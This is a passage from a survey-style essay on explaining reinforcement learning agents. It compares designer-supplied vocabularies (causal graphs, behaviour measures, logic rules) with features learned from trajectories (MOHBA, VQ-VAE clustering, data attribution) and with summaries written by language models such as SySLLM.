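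Madumal and colleagues add causes to the vocabulary by having a designer draw a graph of the task's variables. Arrows show which variables affect which, and each arrow has an action attached. For a simplified version of StarCraft II, the graph covers nine variables and four actions. While the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each part of the graph by regression on the agent's experience. To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the variables that bring reward, and reports the beginning and end of the chain.

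Suppose a player asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The program computes the feature values that would have made barracks the better choice, compares them with the actual values and keeps the differences. In the published example, the agent has one depot, and barracks would have made sense with three. The program answers that the agent built a depot because having more depots helps it destroy more units and buildings. A list of important moments could not provide this answer, because the question is about something that did not happen.

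The team tested these explanations on 120 people, who watched clips of the agent and then predicted its next action in eight new ones. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who always chose "I don't know" would have scored 8 out of 16. The average was 10.90 with causal explanations and 8.53 with video alone. A third group read explanations that named the relevant variables but did not connect them in a causal chain, and scored 8.97, hardly better than with video alone. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the causal links, which a person had also supplied. The explanations had no significant effect on trust in the agent, and the study did not compare them with a generic method.

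Even mathematically general methods can depend on features chosen by people who know the task. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) divides the credit for an agent's behaviour among the features the agent observes. A feature's Shapley value is the average change when that feature becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known. The calculation requires no assumptions about the structure of the environment. But the explanation is expressed in terms of these features, so a reader learns something from "velocity contributed most" and very little from "input 4,117 contributed most".

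### A behaviour as a number

Sometimes the thing that needs explaining is a habit. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well except that it plays "The Final Countdown" for one query in ten. No single choice of the song is a mistake, so there is nothing to explain at the level of actions. An explanation of the whole policy would cover far too much. To give people a way to point at the habit itself, they define a behaviour measure as any function

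$$m:\Pi\to\mathbb{R},$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of possible policies. A larger $m(\pi)$ means that the policy $\pi$ shows the behaviour more strongly.

They derive four properties of behaviour from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who analysed being a smoker as being likely to smoke in certain conditions. A behaviour consists of actions that the agent tends to choose, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and is limited in scope. Their example of a warehouse robot that drives too fast towards people has all four properties. The robot chooses to speed up, does so in separate incidents, and can do so more or less often, and its speeding matters only when it is heading for a person. The formal definition is broader than these properties, since it also admits a function that gives every policy the number 7, so the properties are better understood as advice to whoever writes the measure.

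Most of their examples average the policy's action probabilities over a fixed set of observations. This requires no new runs of the agent. It also makes the measure differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's weights would raise or lower it.

Their worked example uses HighJax, a driving simulator in which a car on a four-lane highway can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. A collision costs 1, and at each step the agent can earn up to 0.4 for speed and 0.1 for keeping to the right. The agent first learned to survive by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. After four million steps it began to drive faster and crash more often. Rachum and colleagues chose six observations from training, each two steps before a crash, with two for each of the actions that led to it. The measure is

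$$m_c(\pi)=\tfrac13\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_L}[\pi(\text{left}\mid o)]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_R}[\pi(\text{right}\mid o)]+\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_F}[\pi(\text{faster}\mid o)]\Bigr),$$

where each $D$ contains the two observations for that action. Suppose a policy moves left with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in the first pair, moves right with 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, and speeds up with 0.8 and 0.6 in the third. The averages are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, so $m_c$ is about 0.47. A policy that never took the dangerous action in any of the six would score 0.

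The question "Why does the car crash?" then becomes "Why is $m_c$ high?" Rachum and colleagues describe how three existing methods could be adapted to answer it. The first would find the training records that pushed the measure up, by comparing the gradient of $m_c$ with the gradient each record contributed to training. The second would use Shapley values to divide the measure among the observed features. The third would search for the smallest change to the policy that brings the measure down to a chosen level. The paper proposes a formulation of the problem but does not implement these adaptations or test any explanation method, so there is no evidence yet that explaining a behaviour measure helps anybody.

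The definition applies to any agent, but each measure belongs to one task. Rachum and colleagues measure tailgating as

$$m(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim D_{\text{close}}}\bigl[1-\pi(\text{slower}\mid o)\bigr],$$

where $D_{\text{close}}$ contains observations with another car just ahead. For a trading agent, which has no car ahead and no brake, they write a completely different formula for risk appetite. The tailgating formula also shows how easily a measure can miss its target. A driver who always changes lanes to get away from the car ahead never chooses "slower", and so gets the maximum score for tailgating.

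Choosing the observations is difficult too. Rachum and colleagues point out that one policy may pull out to overtake at 20 metres and another at 10. A measure based on the view at 20 metres would give the second policy a misleadingly low score. Overtaking also takes a sequence of actions, which a measure has to combine. And a policy may behave arbitrarily in situations it never encounters. In the grid, one could measure recklessness as the average probability of stepping into the lava from the start, the ledge and the nook. An agent that has never visited the nook might choose at random there and so score one twelfth, although it never enters the lava in an actual run.

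### Learning rules from a fixed vocabulary

To measure a behaviour, somebody must first know which behaviour to look for. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, need the designer to supply only a vocabulary. They then use inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that outputs logical rules, to find how the agent's actions depend on what the terms in that vocabulary describe.

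The main test is a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch requested shelves and deliver them to a goal. Each robot sees the seven-by-seven square of cells around it and can move forward, turn left or right, and load or unload. The vocabulary has four predicates, which are statements that can be true or false of a situation. They cover what the robot is carrying (nothing, a requested shelf or another shelf) and the direction and distance of any requested shelf, other robot or goal cell in view.

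A program translates each recorded step into these predicates and notes which action the robot took and which ones it did not take. A rule learner called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that would produce the recorded actions. One of the rules it found was

`forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1)`

The part before the symbol `:-` is the action, and the part after it gives the conditions. The robot goes forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

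Such rules are compact, but people can still misread them. Veronese and colleagues say one loading rule applies when an unloaded robot is one cell directly below a requested shelf. But the rule as printed requires a requested shelf at distance zero to both the south and the east, which would put the shelf in the robot's own cell.

They propose four metrics for the rules. The activation rate of an action $a$ is

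$$\alpha(a)=\frac{\text{steps where the agent took } a \text{ and the rules imply } a}{\text{steps where the agent took } a}.$$

In a hundred runs through the grid, the finished agent goes right 200 times, half of them from the corner and half from the ledge. The rule "go right if next to the lava" applies on the ledge but not in the corner, so its activation rate is 0.5. It also applies at the start, where the agent goes up, but the formula does not count that error. The rule "always go right" would have a perfect rate of 1. A rule can therefore have a high activation rate because it is accurate or merely because it is broad.

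In the warehouse, the rate for the complete set of rules rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues describe the rate for a complete set as the sum of the rates for its actions, a sum that could reach 400% with four actions. Even if the 30% is an average, the rules don't describe most of the agents' behaviour. The rate for loading rose substantially during training, while the rates for movement hardly changed. Veronese and colleagues say this is because movements can replace one another (three left turns equal one right turn), but nothing can replace loading.

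Feature coverage is the share of the conditions in the rules that use a given predicate. The published example for one robot has ten rules. Excluding numerical comparisons, they use predicates 24 times, of which 10 concern what the robot is carrying, 8 a requested shelf, 3 another robot and 3 the goal. Feature coverage counts how often a predicate appears in the rules, regardless of how often those rules apply. Veronese and colleagues therefore also test behaviour by randomly changing the details of one predicate at a time and recalculating the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the robot was carrying or where the requested shelf was, and least when they changed the position of the other robot.

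The two remaining metrics compare sets of rules, such as those of two agents or of one agent at two stages of training. Syntactic distance is 1 minus the overlap between the conditions that the two sets attach to an action. Overlap is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both sets. If each set has two rules for loading and one rule is identical in both, the overlap is one third and the distance two thirds. Even changing a threshold from one cell to two makes a rule count as completely different. Semantic distance applies the same formula to the actions the rules imply in a given situation. If one set implies "forward" and the other implies both "forward" and "left", the distance is one half.

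As the two warehouse robots trained, the semantic distance between their rules fell for every action except turning right, but the syntactic distance did not fall significantly. A reader who compared only the text of the rules would have missed that the robots were becoming more alike.

### Testing the rules in other warehouses

Veronese and colleagues then took the rules learned in the small warehouse and calculated their activation rates on traces from three other versions.

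| Version | Grid | Shelves | Requested at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (where the rules come from) | 11 × 10 | 32 | 2 |
| Small/Hard | 11 × 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Large | 20 × 10 | 80 | 2 |
| Large/Hard | 20 × 10 | 80 | 1 |

Activation generally fell for each action, most of all in the two large warehouses. The rate for loading stayed fairly high in every version. Veronese and colleagues show the individual rates in a chart without stating the values, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

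Veronese and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Simple Adversary, a game in which two agents try to stay close to a goal landmark and keep an opponent away from it. The opponent does not know which of the two landmarks is the goal. The rules came from a version with both landmarks placed at random in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. The test versions used a smaller square, from −0.5 to 0.5, and a larger one, from −2 to 2. Activation changed less here than in the warehouse, and they conclude that these rules are quite generalizable.

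This is an unusually clean test of explanation transfer because the vocabulary stays the same. "Requested shelf, one cell north" means the same thing in a large warehouse as in a small one. If the rules describe behaviour less well in the new warehouse, the cause can't be that the words no longer apply. A shared vocabulary allows an explanation from one environment to be checked in another, but doesn't guarantee that it will be true there.

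Activation may have fallen because no rule in the published example applies to an unloaded robot that is still searching for a requested shelf. Every rule requires a shelf, another robot or a goal to be in view, and every rule for an unloaded robot requires a requested shelf in view. The robot can see at most 49 cells, out of 110 in the small warehouse and 200 in the large one. Searching probably takes up more of its time in a large warehouse, and also when only one shelf is requested. Loading depends only on the robot's immediate surroundings, which don't change with the size of the building. Some parts of an explanation can therefore transfer while others fail, and a single score for all the rules wouldn't show this.

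The better result in Simple Adversary is harder to interpret. Its rules are broad (one is "move left if the goal landmark is at most 15 units to the west"), and the activation rate doesn't penalise a rule for applying too often. The vocabulary was also scaled for the original game. It covers distances up to 20 units, but in the largest square the two landmarks can be 40 units apart along one axis.

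Veronese and colleagues trained agents in the different versions, but they do not specify whether the test traces came from those agents or from the original ones. If the traces came from the original agents, the test measures how well an explanation of an agent holds when that agent moves to a new environment. If they came from the newly trained agents, it measures whether the explanation of one agent fits another, and activation may have fallen because the new agents learned something different.

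In either case, the test covers only versions of one task. The warehouse rules can't be scored in Simple Adversary because it has no shelves. Veronese and colleagues also didn't test a generic explanation on the same traces, so we can't tell from their results whether task-specific features transfer better or worse than generic ones.

### Labour, missing concepts and preconceptions

The obvious drawback of this approach is that someone has to write the predicates for each task, along with the code that determines when they are true. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that a weakness of their method is that a person must provide the causal model beforehand. The model also grows with the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that the model needs an equation for every combination of action and variable, which makes 36 for the simplified StarCraft.

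Defenders can answer that the designer does only a modest part of this work. Madumal and colleagues argue that specifying which variable affects which is much easier than modeling the environment, and a program learns the equations. Four predicates were enough to produce rules for the warehouse. The same vocabulary can also be used for every agent trained on a task, so the work of choosing it is spread over all the comparisons people make with it.

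Software can also do some of the work. *EXPIL* (2024) describes a system that invents predicates from general physical concepts and demonstrations by a trained agent, then builds a policy from rules that use them, so nobody has to write predicates by hand for each game. But people still chose the physical concepts, which suit games about moving objects better than they would suit drug treatment.

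Missing concepts are a more serious problem, because a rule learner can't use a distinction that its vocabulary lacks. Veronese and colleagues also studied a car at an intersection that could speed up, slow down or keep its speed. The rules captured the first two actions well but the third poorly. The researchers suggest that keeping a low speed is quite different from keeping a high one. But they built their predicates from the vehicles' positions alone, so no rule could refer to the car's speed, although the agent observed it. The warehouse vocabulary may have a similar gap, since none of its predicates records which way the robot is facing. Veronese and colleagues don't specify whether "north" means straight ahead or compass north. Straight ahead would cause no problem, but if they mean compass north, the rules often can't determine whether the robot should turn or go forward, which would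 be another reason for the low rates for movement.

Defenders reply that the low activation rate for keeping speed exposed the gap in the vocabulary. A designer can add a predicate for speed, learn the rules again and see whether the rate improves. This is an advantage of having an explicit vocabulary and a score for how well it fits. The reply is weaker for behaviour that nobody anticipated, such as the physics exploits in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment. A low activation rate would show that the rules were failing, but somebody would still have to watch the agents to find out what they had discovered.

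The designer's preconceptions can also shape an explanation that appears to work. In Madumal and colleagues' method, regression can estimate how strongly one variable affects another, but it can't add a causal link that the designer left out. An explanation may then describe the designer's theory of StarCraft more than the agent's reasons. Madumal and colleagues checked for this by using their models to predict the agents' actions. The best accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft but 56.9% for a walking robot, whose continuous actions were hard to model accurately. The check is useful, but a model can predict an action correctly and still give the wrong reason for it.

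Defenders can point out that leaving out the vocabulary doesn't remove preconceptions, because viewers bring their own to an unlabelled clip and nobody writes those down. A critic can see from the tailgating formula that it penalises changing lanes, and can propose a better one. But somebody still has to notice the problem and know which situations should count as the same. For the overtaking example, Rachum and colleagues suggest learning a representation that places equivalent situations close together, so that views at 10 and 20 metres would count as one behaviour. The grouping would then come from data, even if a person still supplied the word "overtaking".

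## The case for features learned from trajectories

In the study of cars at an intersection, a low activation rate showed that the vocabulary lacked a concept, but the researchers had to work out themselves that it was speed. A model trained on recorded runs learns whatever distinctions help it reproduce the states and actions in them, without starting from a list of concepts. It can therefore learn distinctions that nobody has a word for.

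Most such models work by compression. An encoder network turns a trajectory into a short code, a decoder network tries to reconstruct the agent's actions from that code, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the errors. Suppose that in a hundred runs through the six-cell grid, the agent goes straight to the goal in 60, bumps into the outer wall and then takes the same route in 39, and walks into the lava in one. If the code can have only two values, the model makes the fewest errors by using one for the direct runs and the other for the runs that begin with a bump. This grouping requires neither a definition of "bumping into the wall" nor the rewards.

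Features learned from trajectories can describe a whole stretch of behaviour, such as an overtaking manoeuvre, whereas a Q-value gap describes only a single moment. Omidshafiei and colleagues add that a method that doesn't use rewards also works on data from people, or from agents that explore out of curiosity.

Compression has a matching weakness, because common habits shape the features more than rare disasters do. The run that ended in the lava has to share a code with one of the larger groups, since a separate code would prevent very few errors. By contrast, the Q-value gap would mark the start cell as important even if the agent never made the fatal move, provided the agent's value estimates were accurate.

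### Groups of agents and their members

Omidshafiei and colleagues designed the Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA) for tasks with several agents. The model assumes that each trajectory $\tau$ depends on hidden variables at two levels. A joint variable $z_\omega$ describes what the group is doing, such as cooperating or competing, and a local variable $z_\alpha^i$ describes what agent $i$ is doing. The joint variable influences the local ones. Each agent's local variable and the current state determine how likely the agent is to take each action.

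The exact probability of the data is an integral over all possible values of the hidden variables, which is too hard to compute. MOHBA instead maximises an objective derived as a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

$$
\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t,i}\log \pi_\theta^i(a_t^i\mid s_t,z_\alpha^i)\Bigr]}_{\text{reconstruction}}
-\beta\Bigl(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_\phi(z_\alpha^i\mid\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_\alpha^i\mid z_\omega)\bigr)\Bigr]}_{\text{local}}
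+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q_\phi(z_\omega\mid\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_\omega)\bigr)\Bigr]}_{\text{joint}}\Bigr)
$$

$\theta$ and $\phi$ are network weights. Each $q$ is a distribution that an encoder produces from the whole trajectory, and each $p$ is a prior, the model's distribution without that information. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The environment's dynamics do not appear because they don't depend on anything the model learns, so MOHBA needs no simulator.

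The reconstruction term is high when the model gives high probability to the actions that the agents took. An action with probability 0.9 contributes −0.11, and one with probability 0.1 contributes −2.30. The local term penalises any description of an individual agent that doesn't follow from the description of the group. The joint term keeps the group codes close to their prior, and $\beta$ sets the weight of both penalties relative to the reconstruction term. Omidshafiei and colleagues chose a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions for the joint prior because it produces discernible clusters, so the clusters in their plots are partly a result of that choice.

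In the hill-climbing example, two repetitions with similar returns ended on different hills. Omidshafiei and colleagues trained MOHBA on 25,000 trajectories saved during the 50 repetitions. Its joint codes separated these two repetitions immediately, and its local codes showed that agent 1 had behaved the same way in both, while agents 0 and 2 had not. Another cluster contained trajectories from early in training, when the agents had not settled on any hill.

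A game with two agents shows why the joint variable is useful. Both agents earn a reward if at least one is in region A and the other is in A or B. Each agent learned to visit either region, which allows four combinations, but the joint codes formed only three clusters, one for each rewarded combination. MOHBA had no access to the rewards, so it must have found these clusters from the agents' movements. In one training run, the group kept switching between two clusters, and the switching could be traced to agent 1 using the local codes.

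Omidshafiei and colleagues compared MOHBA with a recurrent network (LSTM) that predicts the next action and with a flat version of MOHBA that has no local variables. They measured the error in reconstructing actions and the average distance between a cluster's trajectories and its mean, both of which are better when lower.

| Model | Action error, hills | Spread within clusters, hills | Action error, two-agent game | Spread within clusters, two-agent game |
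|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4.8 | 0.47 | 2.9 | 0.34 |
| Flat version | 6.9 | 0.18 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| MOHBA | 1.3 | 0.17 | 2.4 | 0.16 |

MOHBA reconstructs actions much better than the flat version, but its clusters are hardly any tighter. The hierarchy's benefit is that it shows what each agent contributes.

To test how much information the joint codes retain, Omidshafiei and colleagues sorted the hill-climbing trajectories into five equal classes by how far apart the agents finished, then trained a small network to predict the class from the joint code alone. The network was right for 54% of the held-out trajectories, compared with 20% for guessing. A similar test with the agents' total returns gave 61%. The codes evidently contain information about rewards that MOHBA never received, though not enough for reliable predictions. The first test still needed a hand-made feature to define the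 classes, namely how far apart the agents finished.

Because scores can hide differences in behaviour, *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026), a paper on agents with several objectives, describes an encoder that gives similar runs similar codes and combines the codes of a policy's runs into one vector. People choosing a policy can then check whether policies with similar scores also behave similarly. An encoder could meet the similarity requirement by giving every run the same code, so the training adds a penalty with two parts. The first applies to any number in the code whose standard deviation is below 1, which discourages numbers that barely change from run to run. The second grows with the squared covariance of each pair of numbers, which discourages numbers that duplicate each other.

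The most demanding test of MOHBA used OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents. OpenAI had published policies from four stages of training, labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". Omidshafiei and colleagues recorded 100 trajectories from each stage, mixed them and trained MOHBA on them without the labels. They then coloured the codes by label and judged by eye that the clusters corresponded well to the colours, but did not calculate a rate of agreement.

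Each label also applies to a whole policy, so a game played by the "ramp use" agents counts as ramp use even if nobody touches a ramp. MOHBA may have separated the four stages by some other difference in the agents' behaviour. And since people had already noticed all four behaviours, the test doesn't show whether MOHBA would have found the physics exploits before anyone had watched the agents. The strongest reason for wanting such a method is that it might find behaviours nobody has noticed yet.

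### From sequences to clusters with names

MOHBA gives each agent one local code for a whole trajectory, although an agent may do several different things in one trajectory. Rishav and colleagues instead divide the trajectory into segments. Their method also needs no rewards and works offline, from recorded data alone.

It begins with a transformer, a network that processes each step of a sequence in the context of other steps. The transformer turns the states and actions into vectors. A vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, then replaces each vector $h$ with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors $e_1,\dots,e_K$, called a codebook:

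$$k=\arg\min_j \lVert h-e_j\rVert.$$

The number $k$ is the code. A decoder tries to rebuild the original sequence $x$ from the codebook entries. The standard loss for a VQ-VAE is

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lVert \mathrm{sg}(h)-e_k\rVert^2+\beta\lVert h-\mathrm{sg}(e_k)\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt sequence and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The reconstruction error comes first. The other two terms move the codebook entry towards the encoder's output and the output towards the entry. During training, Rishav and colleagues at first give the decoder the true earlier steps and later make it rely increasingly on its own predictions.

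A codebook has up to 128 entries in their experiments, too many for a person to name. The program therefore builds a graph in which each code is a point. The link between two codes depends on how often one follows the other and on how close their vectors are. Spectral clustering, a method that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the links, then divides the graph so that the links it cuts are weak. For two groups $A$ and $B$, the cost of a cut is

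$$\mathrm{cut}(A,B)=\sum_{i\in A,\;j\in B} S_{ij},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the weight of the link between codes $i$ and $j$. Practical versions also adjust for the size of the groups.

Rishav and colleagues want nearby codes to end up in the same cluster, but the weight in their printed formula increases with distance. Suppose three codes lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and the weight between two codes equals the distance between them. Separating the code at 10 from the others cuts a total weight of 19, but separating the code at 1 cuts only 10, so the minimum cut puts the two most distant codes together. The mistake may be confined to the printed formula, but anyone who rebuilds the method from the paper would need a weight that decreases with distance.

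To attribute an action to a behaviour, the program trains a separate imitation of the agent on each cluster's data, then finds which imitation best predicts the action the agent took. For continuous actions, it compares squared errors. For discrete actions, it compares cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitation gave to the action. If one imitation gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, their errors are 0.11 and 0.92, so the program attributes the action to the first imitation's cluster. If both give it 0.9, the action fits both behaviours equally well. The result identifies the behaviour that the action resembles but doesn't explain why the agent chose it.

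Rishav and colleagues inspected sample segments and gave the clusters names. These are some of them:

| Cluster | Running cheetah (HalfCheetah) | Small grid with lava (MiniGrid) | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gait transition, braking | Approaching or landing on goals | Moving downwards |
| 4 | Bounding, slight acceleration | Forward motion with exploration | Agent killed |
| 5 | Falling-driven bounding | Stuck at obstacle or wall | Firing randomly from the same location |
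| 7 | Leaping, accelerating | Transition stage | Moving left |
| 9 | Initial states of sequence | Transition stage | Filling oxygen |

Some of these clusters are what one would hope for. "Filling oxygen" is a purposeful activity that takes many steps, and nobody had defined oxygen for the model. The cheetah's clusters separate leaping while speeding up from leaping while slowing down, a distinction a designer might not have thought of. However, "moving left" is little more than an action, "agent killed" is something that happens to the agent, and "initial states of sequence" describes a position in the recording.

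The names in MiniGrid are the least informative. Of the ten clusters numbered 2 to 11, five have names that refer to exploration, such as "exploration variety" and "exploration within grid", and two are named "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues attribute the repeated exploration clusters to their data, which came from imperfectly trained agents that still explored a lot. They may well be right, and if so, the method described the agents accurately. But a person who learns that an agent alternates between several kinds of exploration still can't tell how those kinds differ.

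Cluster 5 in MiniGrid is clearly named "stuck at obstacle or wall", but Rishav and colleagues also give it as their example of a cluster whose meaning is hard to verify by eye. A clear name can therefore make an interpretation seem more certain than it is. They also acknowledge that behaviours may overlap when transitions are frequent or noisy, as in HalfCheetah.

In an earlier version of the paper, Rishav and colleagues supported the clusters and attributions mainly with examples. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has a stronger evaluation, in which their method outperformed baselines that attribute decisions to whole trajectories. It did better on fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence in four environments. These results favour short segments over whole trajectories as the unit of explanation. They don't establish that each cluster's name is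 correct, since people may prefer an explanation, and a cluster may be coherent, even if the name is wrong.

### Tracing a decision to training data

Attribution can also mean finding the experience that led an agent to make a decision. In *Trajectory-Based Explainability Framework for Offline RL*, Deshmukh et al. encode the trajectories in an agent's training data, individually and in sets, then estimate how sensitive a decision is to each set. The framework works with grids, Atari games and simulated robots. One way to measure a set's influence is to train a new policy without it and see how behaviour changes. This comparison is better evidence of a cause than resemblance is.

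In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) adapted this approach to agents with two competing objectives. Their cheetah must balance speed against energy use, and a user sets the weights. For each of three settings, they recorded 25 episodes of up to 500 steps and cut them into overlapping pieces of 20 steps. The agent was itself a transformer, so they used its output to encode the pieces, then clustered the codes. They trained one policy on all the data, as a stand-in for the original agent, and another for each cluster, leaving out that cluster's data.

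The influence of a cluster on objective $i$ is the relative loss in return when the cluster is missing,

$$\Delta R^i=\frac{R^i_{\text{full}}-R^i_{\text{without}}}{R^i_{\text{full}}}.$$

Rajapakse and colleagues regard a loss on both objectives as weak evidence, because it may only mean that the remaining data were poor. So they look instead for clusters whose removal improves one objective and harms the other. Their printed score is $\lvert w_1\Delta R^1-w_2\Delta R^1\rvert$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the user's weights. The second $\Delta R^1$ must be a misprint for $\Delta R^2$, since with equal weights this score would always be zero.

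For example, suppose that removing a cluster of long leaps lowers the cheetah's return for speed by 20% and raises its return for saving energy by 10%. With equal weights, the corrected score is $\lvert 0.5\times 0.2-0.5\times(-0.1)\rvert=0.15$. If the removal lowered both returns by 20%, the score would correctly be 0, because the balance between the objectives wouldn't change. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, however, the same loss would score 0.10. Scores for different preferences are therefore hard to compare.

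This kind of attribution is less general than behaviour discovery. Rajapakse and colleagues need the rewards for both the encoder and the score, and they have to train a new policy for every cluster. The results describe the stand-in policy, so they apply to the original agent only to the extent that the stand-in learned to act for the same reasons.

### One encoder for several tasks

Like the method of Rishav and colleagues, MOHBA has shown only method transfer, because it learns new features in each environment. Its input for each agent is a position on a plane in the hill-climbing task and a list of 100 numbers in hide-and-seek, so a network built for hill-climbing couldn't accept the hide-and-seek data. Testing explanation transfer would require features that keep their meaning from one task to the next.

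Recent work has produced encoders that cover several tasks, mostly to help agents learn. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, use one encoder for a sequence of MiniGrid tasks that involve navigation, picking up objects and unlocking doors. For each task, they store about 256 competent policies that behave differently. When a new task arrives, the encoder helps select a varied set of old policies, and a short trial determines which one to train further. Agents trained this way learned more of the tasks and recovered faster when an old task returned. The policy that did best on an old task was often not the best starting point for a new one.

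Contrastive training adjusts the encoder to place two altered versions of the same episode close together and away from other episodes. Lillo and Cheney found that learning a new task can shift the codes of old policies even though the policies haven't changed. They limit this drift by continuing to train on stored episodes, keeping the new encoder close to a frozen copy of the previous one, and recomputing the stored codes.

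The same drift would be a serious problem for explanations, because a person who had named one region of the space "searching for a key" could find after further training that the name no longer fit. The shared space also depends on the tasks being similar. The encoder receives 11 symbolic features at each step, which suit grids with the same kinds of objects but would not extend to Seaquest.

An encoder can serve several tasks well without making behaviour comparable between them. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) describes agents that use a single encoder for several StarCraft tasks to look up relevant past trajectories. For retrieval, the encoder should keep the tasks apart. One variant produced small clusters that overlapped with those of other tasks, which raised the risk of retrieving irrelevant trajectories. To compare behaviour across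 tasks, we would want some overlap, so that a retreat on one map lies close to a retreat on another.

The StarCraft results offer some support for leaving rewards out. When the encoder's input included the total reward still to come, the agents' average return fell from 14.5 to 13.5. In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), however, an agent trained on people's preferences between trajectories learned faster when the trajectory codes approximated the true reward more closely. The paper therefore adds environment-specific codes for continuous tasks, including one based on the reward for a reaching task. The findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Preferences depend on what people value, so a code that already contains the reward leaves less to learn. But such a code would be a poor way to discover that agents with equal returns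 behave differently.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task-Agnostic Motifs to Capture the Continuous Nature of Animal Behavior*, object to dividing behaviour into discrete units. They argue that animals combine a limited set of basic movements to meet different demands, and they model behaviour as a continuously changing mixture of these motifs. They tested the model on a gridworld with several tasks, a labyrinth and freely moving animals. If they are right, a cluster called "transition stage" may be an artefact of forcing a gradual change into separate categories. However, a mixture is harder to put into words. "Mostly bounding, with some braking" is still clear, but a blend of five motifs may not be.

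Agents can also be compared without training an encoder. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) starts from a fixed collection of recorded steps and calculates the probability each agent assigns to each recorded action, without running the agents. Each step becomes a coordinate. The method subtracts each agent's mean log-probability, so that overall confidence doesn't count as a difference in behaviour. If one agent's log-probabilities for two steps are −1 and −3 and another's are −2 and −4, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the two agents occupy the same point. Each coordinate means the same thing for every agent because it refers to a particular action in a particular situation. Unlike MOHBA, however, the method needs access to the agents' probabilities, and it can compare agents only in situations that all of them can process.

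Agents built on language models make that condition easier to meet because their observations and actions are text. *Divergent Paths* (2026) uses a fixed text encoder to turn every action and every response from the environment into a vector, so trajectories from any task are paths through the same space. To predict early in a run whether it will succeed, the method compares the beginning of the run with the average successful run and the average failed run. Those averages come from sample runs of the same task, so each new task needs its own averages even though the encoder stays the same.

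## The case for description by language models

A person still has to put a numbered cluster into words, whereas a pretrained language model can write the description itself. Supporters argue that the model's general knowledge replaces much of what a designer would otherwise have to supply for each task.

Someone still has to name the objects in the environment, because interaction data alone can't distinguish lava from an overdose. But once the word "lava" is in the transcript, a language model can connect it with danger, and keys with locked doors, without anyone defining those relations. The designer also leaves it to the model to identify behaviours. SySLLM, the system built by Admoni and colleagues, described one MiniGrid agent as following a "right-wall method", which meant walking ahead until it met an obstacle and then turning. Nobody had written a predicate for wall-following, which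 is a familiar way through a maze.

Some evidence suggests that this knowledge extends well beyond grids. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4o played Atari games from images without any training on them. It identified the right strategy in Freeway, which is to keep moving up the road, and scored 21 points, far more than a standard learning agent after 250,000 steps. In Gravitar it outscored the same kind of agent after 2.5 million steps. GPT-4o was good at understanding objects and objectives but poor at executing individual moves. That weakness matters less for explanation, because an explainer has to understand the game but doesn't have to play it.

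### From a log to a summary

SySLLM's captioner has two parts, one for observations and one for actions:

$$C_{\text{obs}}:\mathcal{O}\to\Sigma^*,\qquad C_{\text{act}}:\mathcal{A}\to\Sigma^*.$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are the sets of possible observations and actions, and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings. On the ledge of the six-cell grid, the captions might be "goal to the right, lava below" and "move right".

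The program runs the trained agent for 50 episodes and logs the episode number, the step number, the two captions and the reward so far at every step. The log then goes into a prompt. In the 2025 version, the prompt's four parts are general instructions, a description of the environment, advice on interpreting the captions, and instructions for the output, with the log attached at the end. In the latest version, the log is listed as one of the four parts, and the advice on interpretation is no longer listed.

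GPT-4 Turbo writes ten candidate summaries from this prompt, which differ because the model samples its words partly at random. An embedding model turns each summary $T_i$ into a vector $\phi(T_i)$, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The program computes the centre of the $K$ candidates and each one's distance from it:

$$c=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\phi(T_i),\qquad d_i=\lVert\phi(T_i)-c\rVert.$$

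The method ranks the candidate summaries by distance from the centre and keeps the one whose rank is closest to $K/2$, which is the fifth when $K = 10$. Admoni and colleagues chose the middle rank as a compromise between summaries near the centre, which tend to be general, and those further out, which contain more detail about particular situations. The rule gives reasonable protection against one eccentric summary, but not against a mistake that most of the candidates share, because it compares them only with one another and not with the log.

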